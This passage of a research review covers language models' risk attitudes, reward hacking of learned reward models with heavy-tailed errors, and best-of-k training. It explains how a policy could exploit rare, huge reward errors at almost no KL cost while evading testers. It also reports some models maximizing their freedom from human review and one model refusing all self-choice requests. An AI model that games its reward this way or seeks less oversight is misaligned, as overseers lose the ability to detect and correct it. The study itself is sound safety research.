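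The models differed most in realistic scenarios. Most were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of the 13 scenarios, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of these, an AI system can either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. Opus 5 chose the 14, and wrote that oversight catches its errors and that it doesn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol took the gamble even when the sure option was 34, because the gamble's average was higher.

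Opus 5's choice may not show risk aversion. A model that places little value on extra autonomy has little reason to gamble for more, whatever its attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate how much a model values a good from its attitude to risk. The other two models' choices are easier to interpret, and more worrying, because those models treated their own freedom from oversight as a number to maximize.

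Context affected the older models' choices more often. The scenario or the stated use of the tokens shifted GPT-4o's choices in 10 of 21 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13. The choices of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted in only one condition, a decision about a teachers' pension fund, where both became cautious.

The researchers had to exclude Claude Opus 5.5 from the main analysis because it refused to answer so often. It refused every request to choose for itself, even when the tokens had no use. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. This difference looks like a reaction to the wording, so it is weak evidence about the model's attitude to risk.

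### Many bets in a row

Agents often make a series of choices, and some older models handled this badly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 100 imaginary dollars and a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so each bet lost 10 percent on average and the best policy was to stop immediately. In half the games every bet was 10 dollars, and in the other half the model could bet anything from 5 to 100 dollars.

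With fixed bets, between 0 and 3.1 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. With variable bets, the range was 5 to 72 percent. Larger bets make bankruptcy more likely, so the researchers tested three of the models again with the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to bet the maximum every time, and the other could bet less. The group that could bet less still went bankrupt more often, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

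The freedom to change the bet after a loss seems to matter most. Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in at most 5 percent of games when the bet stayed the same, even if the model had chosen the amount. When it could choose a new bet each round, with the same $70 maximum, it went bankrupt in 85 percent of games.

Goals had a separate effect in a second game, where each round offered a safe exit and three losing gambles with different spreads. Prompts that asked the model to set its own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19 to 36 percent. Large bets can make sense when the target is fixed, because a few of them usually give the best chance of reaching it in a losing game. But in about half of these games the model raised its target during play, so reaching it would not have ended the gambling.

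An instruction to maximize the final balance had no clear effect on bankruptcy in the second game. In the slot-machine game, an instruction to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between fixed and variable betting. These models were reckless because they didn't follow expected value, which is the opposite of why an agent that takes option B is reckless. Newer models that calculate expected value more consistently might avoid the slot machine, but that would not make them safer with long shots.

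### Gambling on an uncertain answer

In all of these tests, the model was given the odds or could infer them from past results. When deciding whether to answer a difficult question, a model must instead estimate its own chance of being right. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and told them how responses would be scored. In one version, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 8, and a refusal scored 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if it is more than 89 percent confident.

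In an extreme version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Six models from 2024 refused only 6 to 42 percent of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93 to 99 percent of the time. They could reason about expected value but often failed to do so while answering a question.

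Models scored higher when the task was split into three separate prompts for answering the question, estimating confidence and deciding whether to submit the answer. With the 8-point penalty, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31, still below the 0 for refusing every question. Two early reasoning models had higher scores and also improved with the split, o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. More recent models readily calculate averages, which should help them decide whether to submit, but that decision is still limited by the accuracy of their confidence estimates.

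### Tests with tiny probabilities

A model's choices at even odds tell us very little about whether it would choose option B. An agent that ignored every chance below 1 percent and one that ignored none would give identical answers throughout the Rethink Priorities benchmark, but they could make opposite choices between A and B. Ge and colleagues' gambles have the same limitation, since their lowest probability was 10 percent.

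The closest test to option B uses the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. The average prize is infinite, but most models gave a small sum, with a median of 10 or 20 dollars depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the answers. Even when the models had to calculate the expected value first, 23 of the 28 gave a finite price.

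The models behaved very differently when the game stopped after 20 tosses, as in the capped version described earlier, where the average prize is 21 dollars. Huang and colleagues classed 25 or 26 of the 28 models as tracking this average. The top prize, which has a chance of one in 524,288, contributes two of the 21 dollars. It is almost the same gamble as option B, with about twice the chance of half the prize, and a model that bids 21 dollars gives it full weight.

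Many models therefore offered less for the unlimited game than for the limited one, although the unlimited game pays at least as much for every possible sequence of tosses. No agent that respects stochastic dominance would do this. A plausible explanation is that the models report the average payoff when it is finite and otherwise give an amount that sounds reasonable. If so, their modest bids for the unlimited game are poor evidence of caution.

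In another version, the model had 10,000 dollars and could play the unlimited game 100 times, paying the same price each time. Between 13 and 15 of the 28 models bid the maximum of 100 dollars a game, committing all their money. An agent maximizing expected value would accept this price, but more than half the time, 100 games would pay back less than 1,000 dollars in total, and the chance of recovering the full 10,000 is below 2 percent.

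These were stated prices for an imaginary game, and models may choose between gambles differently from how they price them. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) measured the preferences of one small model, Gemma 2 9B, by asking it to price gambles and by having it choose between pairs of them. The two methods gave noticeably different results. It is also unclear whether answers to such questions predict how a model acts, for instance whether it would cheat on a task for a small chance of a much higher score. Mikaelson and colleagues leave that to future research and also call for tests with very low probabilities of extreme payoffs or disasters.

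## What happens when the learned reward has rare, huge errors?

The prizes in the gambles described so far were real, but a faulty reward model can also create a rare, huge payoff that has no real value. Suppose a reward model scores almost every answer sensibly but scores one strange string of text at 2,000,000. Producing this string once in a million answers would raise a language model's average reward by 2 points, exactly what option B is worth, without helping its users.

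The proxy reward U is the true value V plus an error X. Whether the KL penalty can keep a model from exploiting this error depends largely on how heavy the tail of X is.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy reward that is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite mean. They prove that for any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy achieves that average within that budget.

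To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and a number c. Raise the total probability of all answers with a reward above t to c/t, and lower the probability of everything else slightly to make room. The boosted answers each score more than t, so they add at least c to the average. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

As t grows, the factor c/t shrinks. The logarithm grows, but more slowly than t, because the tail probability of a heavy-tailed reward falls more slowly than any exponential. The penalty therefore approaches zero while the gain stays at c or more, and c can be as large as we like.

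For example, suppose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t², as in the Pareto distribution with a mean of 2. Rewards above a million then have a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds about 20 to the mean, because rewards above a million average two million. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the rewards followed a standard normal distribution instead, raising the mean by even 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

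The gain of 20 becomes cheaper as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Starting probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 |

A stronger penalty doesn't solve the problem. β would have to exceed 130,000 to cancel the gain in the second row, and about 90 million to cancel the gain in the third. The formula for the best policy, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(reward/β), also fails because the resulting products have an infinite sum.

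If the true value V is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, because a tiny KL divergence allows only a tiny shift. For a V with a standard normal distribution, 0.00015 nats can change the average by at most 0.017. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization achieves no more than not optimizing at all, but a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a disaster. If V has a heavy lower tail, so that some rare answers do enormous harm, the same theorem applied to −V shows that a policy can have an arbitrarily bad average with almost no KL divergence.

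Such a policy would be very hard to detect. In the second row, the model does something extreme in one of every 100,000 answers and behaves as it did before training in the rest. A tester who read 1,000 answers would have a 1 percent chance of seeing an extreme answer.

The theorem applies to language models because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. We can therefore turn any distribution over finished answers into a policy for choosing the next token. The KL divergence between two distributions over answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so this conversion doesn't change the total divergence.

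### When optimizing a proxy is useless, and when it is harmful

The outlook is much better when errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that if the true value V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. For example, if V and X are both standard normal, allowing a KL divergence of 50 nats can raise the average proxy reward by about 14, and half of that gain is true value.

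El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a simpler kind of optimization, in which we keep only the options with the highest proxy scores. They ask whether the proxy is still informative about the true value among those options. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Assuming that the error is independent of the true value, they find that the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, that of the error and that of the true value.

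| True value | Error | What happens as we select harder |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The correlation fades very slowly, and true value keeps rising |
| Bounded | Exponential | The correlation drops to zero, and true value levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to where it started |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The proxy becomes almost perfect |
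| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation becomes negative |

The reversal in the third row happens because a power-law error that exceeds some level exceeds it, on average, by an amount proportional to that level. Suppose the error's exponent is 3.5, true value lies between 0 and 1, and we keep every option that scores above 2. Options with a true value of 0 need an error above 2 to qualify, and those that do score 3.33 on average, while options with a true value of 1 need an error above only 1 and average 2.67. Among the options we keep, higher scores therefore tend to go with lower true value.

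Even a high correlation between proxy and true value gives limited protection. With power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selection can start to backfire when we keep a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. This threshold is about half of all options at a correlation of 0.9, and 14 percent at 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

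They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the correlation between test scores and true scores was 0.8. The version with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence about real recommendation systems.

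### Errors that depend on the true value

All the results in the table assume independence, which real errors probably violate. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on answers that ramble.

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which light-tailed errors limit how much selecting for high scores improves true value, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value. True value has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 receive errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers receive accurate scores. The highest scores then come almost entirely from answers in this middle range that received large positive errors. The average true value ends up no higher than 1, however hard we select for high scores.

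El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value. But its tail is thickest for the worst options, so selecting for the highest scores pushes the average true value of the selected options towards minus infinity.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when true value and error are both normal but correlated. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the options that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

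m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If true value varies more than the error, true value keeps rising as we select harder on the proxy. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, although the correlation between proxy and true value among the selected options still falls to zero.

The formula also shows how light-tailed errors can do harm. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5. The average true value is then −m/4, so each extra point of proxy reward lowers it by a quarter of a point. Errors like these could help explain why language models get worse when developers optimize a reward model too hard, even if its scores are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that dependence between the error and the true value is the cause, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

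Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example shows that a thinner tail isn't always safer. In it, the largest errors occur on the least valuable options. When errors start at 1 and have an exponent of 3, options scoring above 10 have an average true value of about 0.01. With a thinner tail, at an exponent of 5, that average falls to about 0.0001. To predict what optimization will do, we therefore need to know which options receive the large errors as well as how large the errors get.

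### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem about heavy tails shows that policies with high reward and low KL divergence exist, but not that training leads to them. Kwa and colleagues think that when developers subtract a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing, so true value could grow too. They expect catastrophic Goodhart mainly under two other arrangements.

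In one approach, developers cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold it near a target, as some early RLHF work did. Suppose a model can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. With heavy tails, it can raise its average reward by exploiting larger errors. To stay within the cap, it must then reduce KL divergence elsewhere, either by exploiting errors less often or by letting its ordinary answers drift back to the starting model's quality. Once most of the reward comes from errors, letting quality drift back lowers the average reward far less than exploiting errors less often.

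In the other arrangement, developers apply a bounded function to the average reward and then subtract the KL penalty. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the model can improve the objective only by reducing the KL divergence. With heavy-tailed errors, the model can reduce the divergence almost to zero and keep its high average reward, but its true value then returns to the starting level.

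Sampling also makes rare errors hard to exploit. An answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion would almost certainly never appear in a training run, so training would have to reach it in stages, with small exploits making larger ones more likely. A search that works directly on the reward model doesn't depend on sampling such an answer by chance.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

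Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 strings of random tokens each. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model. The Pythia-based model's scores for random strings were approximately normal, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. An outlier made Starling's scores for random strings ambiguous, but this matters less because no developer would start from a model that writes random tokens.

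Random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method originally designed to break chatbots' safety training. It changes a text token by token, using the reward model's gradients to find promising changes. The texts it found had only moderately high scores, and Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to write them. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If scores are normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by five standard deviations.

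This is fairly good evidence that the two models don't give rare texts the enormous rewards the theorem requires, but the search covered very few of the more than 10^2,000 possible texts. It also measured the proxy reward, not the error. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, since a heavy-tailed error would make the total heavy-tailed too, but they don't show whether errors depend on true value.

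Tail estimates are also easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated a tail index for the toxicity of four open language models' outputs. The index is zero for exponential-like tails and positive for power laws. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model seemed to raise its index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

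Even the larger sample at first gave misleading indices, between 0.9 and 1.2, which suggested very heavy tails. The toxicity scores were probabilities, so many of the highest bunched up just below 1. After Zhou converted them to an unbounded scale, all four indices were close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues didn't systematically test whether their estimates depended on where they set the start of the tail. But their rewards were unbounded, so they didn't have the bunching problem, and Zhou considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected results.

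Tails may also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated them separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 answers each, and found that they ranged from light to heavy. But it rescaled all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail "heavy" when many answers score close to the maximum. Such tails matter for choosing the best of several answers, but they aren't the kind that makes catastrophic Goodhart possible.

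The most worrying recent measurement comes from a deliberate attack. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to exploit a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model received the answer's tokens without the prompt, so the language model could earn high scores with meaningless sequences. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's. This doesn't establish that the scores were heavy-tailed in the formal sense, because an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, would also pass the test. The setup also differed from ordinary RLHF, where the reward model receives the prompt. Still, the result shows that scores that look normally distributed on ordinary text may not remain so once a model is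 trained to exploit them.

Theoretical guarantees mostly don't cover the heavy-tailed case either. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives performance bounds for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect reward model, but assumes light-tailed noise and lists heavy tails as future work.

### Penalizing large density ratios

KL divergence can stay small even when rare extremes become much more likely, because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. In the worked example, rewards above a million become ten million times more likely. The logarithm of that ratio is only about 16, and multiplying it by the new probability of one in 100,000 gives a negligible contribution to the divergence.

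Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the density ratio before taking the logarithm:

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ P(x) · (P(x)/Q(x))^(α−1)

The order α is above 1, and the formula approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. Using a very high order amounts to limiting the largest density ratio.

With an order of 3, the three policies in the earlier table have divergences of about 6.9, 10.4 and 13.8 nats. The divergence therefore increases as exploits become rarer and more extreme, whereas KL divergence decreases.

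The choice of penalty also changes the best policy. Under a KL penalty with β at 1, if one answer scores 9 points more than another, the best policy multiplies its probability by a factor about 8,100 times as large. Under a Rényi limit of order 2, the factor is proportional to how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold get a probability of zero. An answer 10 points above the threshold therefore gets a factor only ten times as large as an answer 1 point above it.

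Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the average proxy reward can rise, provided the reward's tail is, up to constants, no heavier than e^(−t^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers many heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. For power laws, Hölder's inequality gives a similar limit if the Rényi order is high enough, and any order above 2 is enough in the worked example. Neither limit guarantees that true value rises. Zhang and colleagues' limit also stays above zero when the policy hasn't changed, so it rules out unlimited gains in proxy reward but doesn't ensure that gains are small.

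They tested the penalty by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on scores from a small reward model, then judged the results with a stronger reward model. Because the small reward model's scores looked light-tailed, they made them heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but greatly enlarges the extreme scores.

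With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved further from its starting point, but with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 they rose and levelled off. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards instead, and when they attacked the Skywork model, where they tried orders 2 and 4.

These results favour the Rényi penalty, but it was also the stronger penalty in these runs, because Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence and all the runs used the same β. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. GRPO also limits the effect of a single huge score, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the unlimited rewards in the theorem.

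### Bounding the reward

A more direct remedy is to make huge scores impossible. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR). It subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that always lies between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − reference score)))

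This is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. Equal scores give a reward of 0.5, and even a lead of a million points gives no more than 1. If a policy's average reward starts at 0.5, exploiting a huge error once in 100,000 answers would therefore raise that average by at most about 0.000005.

PAR bounds each answer's reward before averaging. If only the average were bounded, a few enormous scores could still push it up to the ceiling, a problem that Kwa and colleagues describe.

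Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO. The table shows how often another language model preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for answer length. It also shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
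| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score from a reward model averaged from several others | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping also bounds the reward, yet it failed completely, so a bound isn't enough by itself. Fu and colleagues argue that the reward should also rise quickly at first and then flatten out gradually. Clipping may also have failed because its range depends on the average score, which can drift upwards as the model learns to exploit errors.

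The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit over ordinary training because the KL penalty was very weak (β = 0.005). In a separate test with unshaped rewards, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did a simple cap on the score.

On a second dataset, training with unshaped rewards eventually collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, while training with PAR remained stable. Neither method collapsed with Qwen3-4B-Base. PAR made less difference with GRPO, and it did little to improve the best model reached during training. Its main benefit was that developers no longer had to stop training at exactly the right moment.

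These failures also don't look like catastrophic Goodhart. A win rate near zero means that almost every answer had become bad, whereas the policies in the theorem behave normally almost all the time. The experiments show that bounded rewards can prevent ordinary over-optimization, but the case for using them against rare, huge errors still depends on the arithmetic.

Bounding the reward also causes a problem when the extremes are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed because markets are. If its developers clip the reward, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. A ceiling that makes an agent ignore a mistaken score of 2,000,000 would also make it ignore a real payoff of that size, and a floor would make it ignore a real disaster.

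## What happens when only the best attempt counts?

Every gain and loss counts for a stock trader, but a mathematician can fail a thousand times and still succeed if the next proof works. For problems like the mathematician's, developers of language models often measure the best of several attempts, and some now train models to improve that result. When only the best attempt counts, gambling on rare successes can be the right policy.

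### From the average to the maximum

The simplest such measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For rewards that can take any value, the equivalent is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k attempts. *RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies with average rewards of 6 and 5. Their max@2 scores are 6 and 7.5, so the ranking reverses. These numbers fit a policy that always earns 6 and one that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability.

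In the running example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and only the best one counts. If it takes A every time, its best result is 1. If it takes B every time, its max@1,000 is about 1,999, although it ends up with nothing 99.9 percent of the time. B's average reward is twice A's, but its max@1,000 is about 2,000 times A's, because after the first A, further As don't improve the best result. Even if the prize were only 1,001, making B's average reward 0.001, B would still have a higher max@1,000 than A.

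The entropic objective moves gradually from the average to the maximum:

(1/β) · log E[ e^(β·reward) ]

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use this objective to train models on mathematics. The objective approaches the average reward as β approaches zero and the highest possible reward as β grows, while a negative β moves it towards the lowest. It equals the certainty equivalent of an agent with exponential utility, and that agent is risk-seeking in reward whenever β is positive. Option A is worth 1 at every β, while the value of option B rises steeply as β grows.

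| β | Value of option B |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 |
| 0.0000001 | 2.2 |
| 0.000001 | 6.4 |
| 0.00001 | about 619,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 1,862,000 |
| 1 | 1,999,986 |

### Which problems and attempts get the credit

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that training on pass@k amounts to multiplying the ordinary update for each problem by

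k · (1 − p)^(k−1)

This factor is k times the probability that k − 1 other attempts would all fail. With k at 8, it is about 7.5 for a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Zhang and colleagues justify the factor by opportunity cost. If ten attempts already include a correct answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, making that answer more likely helps little, and the model could instead shift some probability to exploring other approaches.

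For a single problem, pass@k rises whenever p does, so the policy that maximizes average reward also maximizes pass@k. Across many problems, the best policies can differ if no single method solves them all. Suppose method X solves 60 percent of problems, method Y solves the other 40 percent, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Always using X gives the best single-attempt accuracy, 60 percent, but ten attempts do no better than one. Choosing X or Y with equal probability on each attempt lowers single-attempt accuracy to 50 percent but raises pass@10 to 99.9 percent.

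Training on max@k also requires a way to divide credit within a group of attempts. The obvious method gives every attempt the best reward in its group, so a poor answer gets credit for appearing alongside a good one. Zhang and colleagues call this hitchhiking. Their method, RSPO, credits each attempt only with the amount by which it would improve on the best of k − 1 others.

That credit is never negative, which Zhang and colleagues consider good for stability. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, argue that this makes the updates needlessly noisy. Their method, MaxPO, sets each attempt's credit by comparing the average best result of groups that include it with that of groups that leave it out, so the credits always sum to zero. The table shows the credit each of the three rules gives when one of four attempts succeeds and k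 is 2.

| Rule | Credit for the success | Credit for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt gets its group's best reward | 1 | 1/3 |
| Improvement over the other attempts (RSPO) | 1 | 0 |
| Groups with the attempt minus groups without it (MaxPO) | 1 | −1/3 |

Zhang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with k set to 2, 4 and 8. The obvious method did worse than RSPO on all five benchmarks, and it got worse as k grew. RSPO tended to work best when k was the same in training and testing.

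The evidence on negative credit favours Takashiro and colleagues. They compared MaxPO with PKPO, an earlier method whose credits are never negative. A rough measure of the noise in the updates was 77.4 percent lower with MaxPO by the end of training on a Llama model. MaxPO's pass@256 was 2.4 percent higher on that model and 5.2 percent higher on a Qwen model. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when k was very small.

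### Lost accuracy and unstable training

Jiang and colleagues also tested PKPO. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its average single-attempt accuracy over six benchmarks was 16.7 percent, compared with 21.4 percent for GRPO, and its pass@32 was slightly lower too. They blame the lack of negative credit, which made the model's answers lose variety quickly.

The paper's own method, RS-GRPO, uses the entropic objective and largely avoids this loss. On the same model, it reached 21.3 percent on single attempts and raised pass@32 from 37.5 to 42.0 percent. Across models, pass@32 rose by about 4 points on average, and three models also gained about 2 points on single attempts. In a larger model, the gains came from problems it never solved after GRPO. With RS-GRPO, it solved 8 percent of these at least occasionally, but it also began to make occasional mistakes on some problems it had always solved.

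Training on the average can make the best answer less likely. Suppose a model gives an answer worth 0.6 in 90 percent of attempts, a worthless answer in 9 percent, and an answer worth 1 in 1 percent. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, an update based on the average raises the probability of the common answer so much that the best answer becomes less likely. With the entropic objective and β at 8, the best answer becomes more likely instead. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a test with 100 options, starting from a policy concentrated on an option worth 0.6. The policy stayed there when β was below 4 and reached the option worth 1 when β was 4 or more.

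A very large β has drawbacks too. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising β beyond some point slows progress towards the best option. In their mathematics experiments, a β of 2 was a good compromise.

Even with these objectives, it is still hard to learn from jackpots that almost never appear. With RS-GRPO, no attempt in a group of 64 can have a weight above 64, however large its reward. In the earlier example, where half of each group takes A and half takes B, a group without a jackpot raises the log-odds of A by about 0.23 when β is 1. A group with a jackpot raises the log-odds of B by 0.5, but such groups are far too rare to offset the others. The agent therefore learns to take A, although B's value under the objective is almost 2,000,000.

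Without such a limit, max@k makes the jackpot easier to find, because another A earns little credit once A is common. If an agent starts with even odds of choosing A or B and goes through a million average updates at a learning rate of 0.1 without a jackpot, training on average reward would leave it choosing B about once in 100,000 attempts. With max@8, it would still choose B about 15 percent of the time, and in a real run it would probably have hit the jackpot by then.

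### Searching for one record-breaking solution

Scientific discovery is the clearest case for ignoring the average. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, January 2026) presents TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model on a single unsolved problem to find one solution better than any known before. The model is only a means to that solution, so a low average reward doesn't matter if one attempt sets a record.

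Average reward is arguably a poor guide when only the best attempt counts. If the fastest known program for a task takes 2,000 microseconds, cutting that to 1,900 may take a breakthrough but barely change a reward based on speed. A model that maximizes its average reward may also settle for safe, fairly good programs and stop trying risky ideas.

TTT-Discover uses the entropic objective and runs for 50 steps of 512 attempts each, or 25,600 in total. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β made early training unstable, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting point to limit how far the reweighted attempts move from the current policy, measured by KL divergence. Most attempts build on an earlier solution, chosen partly by the best result it has led to so far. A run with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from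 OpenAI, cost about $500.

The table compares the results with the records at the time and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model.

| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
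| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | none | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest on fishing nets (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

It set a record on four of these five problems. In a second contest for chip programs, its best entries didn't reliably beat the best human entry.

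The objective was only part of the reason for this success. Yuksekgonul and colleagues repeated the matrix task with parts of the method removed and measured the best program's running time in microseconds.

| Training | Building on earlier solutions | Starting from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic objective | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

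The entropic objective made a large difference when the model could build on earlier solutions, but almost none when it couldn't. This result comes from one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

Seeking extremes is harmless here because a program checks every attempt. Invalid solutions score zero, failures waste only computing time, and anyone can verify the winner. In the mathematics problems, the score is the bound that the researchers want to improve, so a higher score is a real improvement.

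The other tasks leave more room for error. The chip contest's organizers warned that the winning program's lower-precision numbers, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical problems in full workloads. TTT-Discover also set a record on a benchmark for removing noise from gene-activity data, but a biologist who reviewed the result cautioned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights.

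### The optimizer's curse

When scores are only estimates, the option with the highest score is probably worse than it looks. This happens even if the estimates are right on average, because an option is more likely to rank first when its estimate is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 independent copies of option B 10,000 times each. About ten of them will pay out, and each of those will appear to be worth 200 a round. If the agent then picks one of the ten, it will expect 200 a round but receive an average of 2.

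The size of the overestimate depends on the tail of the error distribution. If 1,000 options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score is about 3.2 too high on average. If the errors instead follow the Pareto distribution described earlier, shifted so that its mean is zero, the winner's score is about 54 too high on average.

An overestimated option can still be a good choice. If true values and errors both have a standard normal distribution, the winner among 1,000 options scores about 4.6 and has a true value of about 2.3, far above the average of 0.

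### When more samples stop helping

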